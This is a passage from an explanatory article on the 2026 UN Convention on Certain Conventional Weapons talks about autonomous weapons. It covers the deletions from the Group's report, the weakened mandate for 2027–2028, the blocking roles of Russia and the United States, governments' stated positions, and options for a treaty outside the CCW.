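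Turkey also stated for the record that the report should not be interpreted as requiring states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Under that interpretation, an outside reviewer who suspected that a classifier had learned to recognise mud would have no right to see the images used to train it.

### What disappeared in the last week

On 3 September the chair himself deleted a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, and the chair feared that "should" would make existing obligations look optional. Switzerland called what was left a "minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil called any wholesale deletion "untenable".

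More deletions followed anyway. Human Rights Watch reports that they removed references to ethics and to design and development, as well as the four technical terms in the table. The Group also narrowed the report's scope from international law to IHL, which leaves out human rights law and therefore most uses by police. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two diplomatic sources who attributed late changes and deletions to the United States and Russia. Washington had also formally asked at least six countries for support.

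The Washington Post later reported that the two governments had forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Taken literally, this requirement would have abolished the weapons it covered, because the Group's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes any weapon whose targets are each approved by a person. Governments that want such weapons had an obvious reason to object, but a good reason for removing a requirement that weapons be reliable is harder to find.

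A report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Tan (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, also carries the Post's description of the last day. By the Post's account, the United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers working on the text in a closed meeting, with the UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people. Austria publicly complained that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, which supports the outline of this account but not the number of lawyers.

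Switzerland and Brazil joined the consensus despite their warnings. If they had refused, governments that wanted a treaty would have gone to the Review Conference in November without an agreed text.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol (a treaty attached to the CCW) by the end of that year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

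The conference opened on 16 November with a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda and kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises Politico and NPR reports of the week.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the mandate shrank. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Parts of the account are second-hand because the decisive meetings were closed.

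| Time | Proposed task for the Group |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could really explain |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
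| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Delegates approved the last version. It gives the Group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and governments will decide afterwards whether that instrument will be binding, according to Jurist's report on the draft final document. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty.

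A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument can still produce a treaty. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the resulting treaty in 2024. Losing the word "protocol" was probably worse for the treaty's supporters, because the Group, unlike the cybercrime committee, does not know what kind of instrument it is writing. Still, the Group's previous mandate covered only "elements" of an instrument, and the new one covers the instrument itself. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, could therefore plausibly call the result a step forward.

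### How far the United States blocked a treaty

Accounts differ on which countries caused the collapse. The Guardian attributed it to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Jurist names both countries. Løvold's headline does too, but in the account of the last night, only Russia reportedly rejected the 2:00 wording. Russian delegates reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would let them accept any negotiations.

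These accounts are consistent if the final veto is considered separately from the week before it. Russia seems to have cast the veto, but by then the United States had helped to remove the promise of a binding treaty from the proposal. NPR reported that the United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Nobody knows whether Washington would have accepted a binding mandate if Russia had given way, but its own proposal suggests it would not have.

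Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, like the United States, resisted binding rules. Russia's refusal meant these governments did not have to block the treaty themselves.

### The reasons governments give

Russia maintains that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions. It also expects the weapons to reduce some of the harm of war. American officials likewise argue that existing law provides the framework, and they prefer guidelines and voluntary exchanges about how each country applies it. India supports continued talks but worries that rules might stigmatise a technology with legitimate uses. It also points out that countries face different threats.

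All the governments agree that existing law applies, but the seven that proposed the one-year timetable deny that it is enough. Austria argued in September that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would not settle the questions left open by the last one. Panama went further and suggested that the Group meet for no more than five days a year if it was only going to repeat itself.

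The argument that existing law is enough would also have counted against earlier protocols. General rules of international humanitarian law applied to blinding laser weapons before 1995, but governments agreed on a specific ban, and both Russia and the United States later joined it. An American official could answer that the ban required few armies to give up anything they were using. That is a fair distinction, but it concerns the military value of autonomous weapons more than whether existing law is adequate.

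China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its narrow definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop after launch, so the ban would not apply to a weapon with a working off switch. In September 2026 China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept, reached through "consensus-based negotiations". This is more open to a treaty than Russia's position, but it would still let any one state block an agreement.

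Ukraine has reasons both to oppose and to support limits on autonomous weapons. A rule requiring a live radio link would hurt its defence, because Russia jams its drones. But Russian drones that choose their own targets endanger its people, and an unregulated arms race favours whichever side can build more of them.

Some European governments looked for a compromise. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol. According to a Brazilian diplomat, the governments that wanted a treaty softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

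The ICRC, which has no vote, would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, mainly through limits set before launch. Its reasons are partly legal, because software may fail to recognise a surrender, and partly moral, because it does not think a machine should decide to kill someone. It had asked for binding rules within a year and said it regretted the outcome.

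### The veto and the ways around it

Under the CCW's consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. In September, 70 of them, or about 55 percent, supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. During the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Because the second count includes states that were only open to negotiating, the difference between the two figures does not measure growth in support.

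The veto gives a country more power than it needs to protect its own freedom, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could have let the others write one and then declined to join. Instead, it blocked the negotiations, which kept other governments from using the convention to make rules for themselves.

The Guardian reported that the CCW had produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. This is roughly right: the ban on blinding lasers dates from 1995 and the stricter rules on mines from 1996, while a 2003 protocol deals with unexploded munitions left behind after a war. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) writes that consensus allows single great powers to block progress.

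No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted in one of its committees for a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Løvold. The full Assembly usually votes on such texts in December. In 2024 it passed a similar resolution by 166 votes to 3 (Belarus, North Korea and Russia). These resolutions show what most governments want, but they are not binding.

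Governments can also make a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere, and Løvold reaches the same conclusion. South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September that moving the talks would deepen divisions. India and South Korea also opposed splitting the talks.

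The main objection is that the biggest producers would stay out. China, India, Russia and the United States never joined the mine ban, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. Autonomous weapons are probably more useful to a modern army than mines, so governments under threat would find it even harder to give them up. They are also harder to police, because an inspector can recognise a mine, but the same drone may be legal or illegal depending on its software.

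Still, arms producers sometimes join treaties later. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. The General Assembly adopted it by a vote within days, and China joined in 2020. Even without the main producers, a treaty on autonomous weapons could also make it harder for those countries to buy parts from its members or fight alongside them.

The possibility of a treaty negotiated elsewhere also gives its supporters some influence inside the CCW. Before the September session, Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) said that Israel, Russia and the United States might want an agreed report even though they opposed a treaty. If the CCW produces nothing, other governments have a reason to move to a forum where these three have no veto. Russia said after the adoption that discussing the subject elsewhere would be "counterproductive".

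### American policy and a spoken agreement with China

Many of the design duties that governments dropped or left vague in Geneva already exist in American policy, although American diplomats helped remove some of the wording from the international text. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. The Directive also applies the Pentagon's five AI principles to these weapons, including that systems should be traceable and reliable.

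One explanation is that the United States will accept such rules only if it can change them alone, and it is now changing them. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to produce a new version of the Directive within 90 days, although Small Wars Journal reported that the memorandum itself rewrote it. No new version was public by late September, according to Tan's summary of the Post's report. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, as Stanciuc notes, so the new wording will matter soon.

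The United States and China also discussed military AI in November, when Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement, as Voice of America reported that month. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In 2024, by contrast, both governments stated in writing that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Without a text, it is unclear whether the Shenzhen agreement covers a Harpy, whose operators make their last decision hours before it strikes.

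### Which side of the design question the text takes

The September report supports the design argument on responsibility. Under the report, people remain answerable for what the weapons do, and the Group has warned since 2019 against treating the technology as if it were human. The report is weakest on the design argument's other part, the need for better requirements, interfaces, data and tests. The references to design and development are gone and the details of testing are unsettled, so the report mostly covers how armed forces use a weapon once they have it.

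The report also offers little to people who would rather limit what machines may do. According to Human Rights Watch, it restricts weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which were already unlawful to use. It does not include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people.

The Group could still give more attention to weapon design in 2027. France wants experts to work on tests, modified weapons and software that changes its own mission, and the United States has suggested subgroups for specific legal and technical questions. A rule requiring armies to review a weapon again after a major software update would address a known cause of accidents, and both governments have said the subject needs more work.
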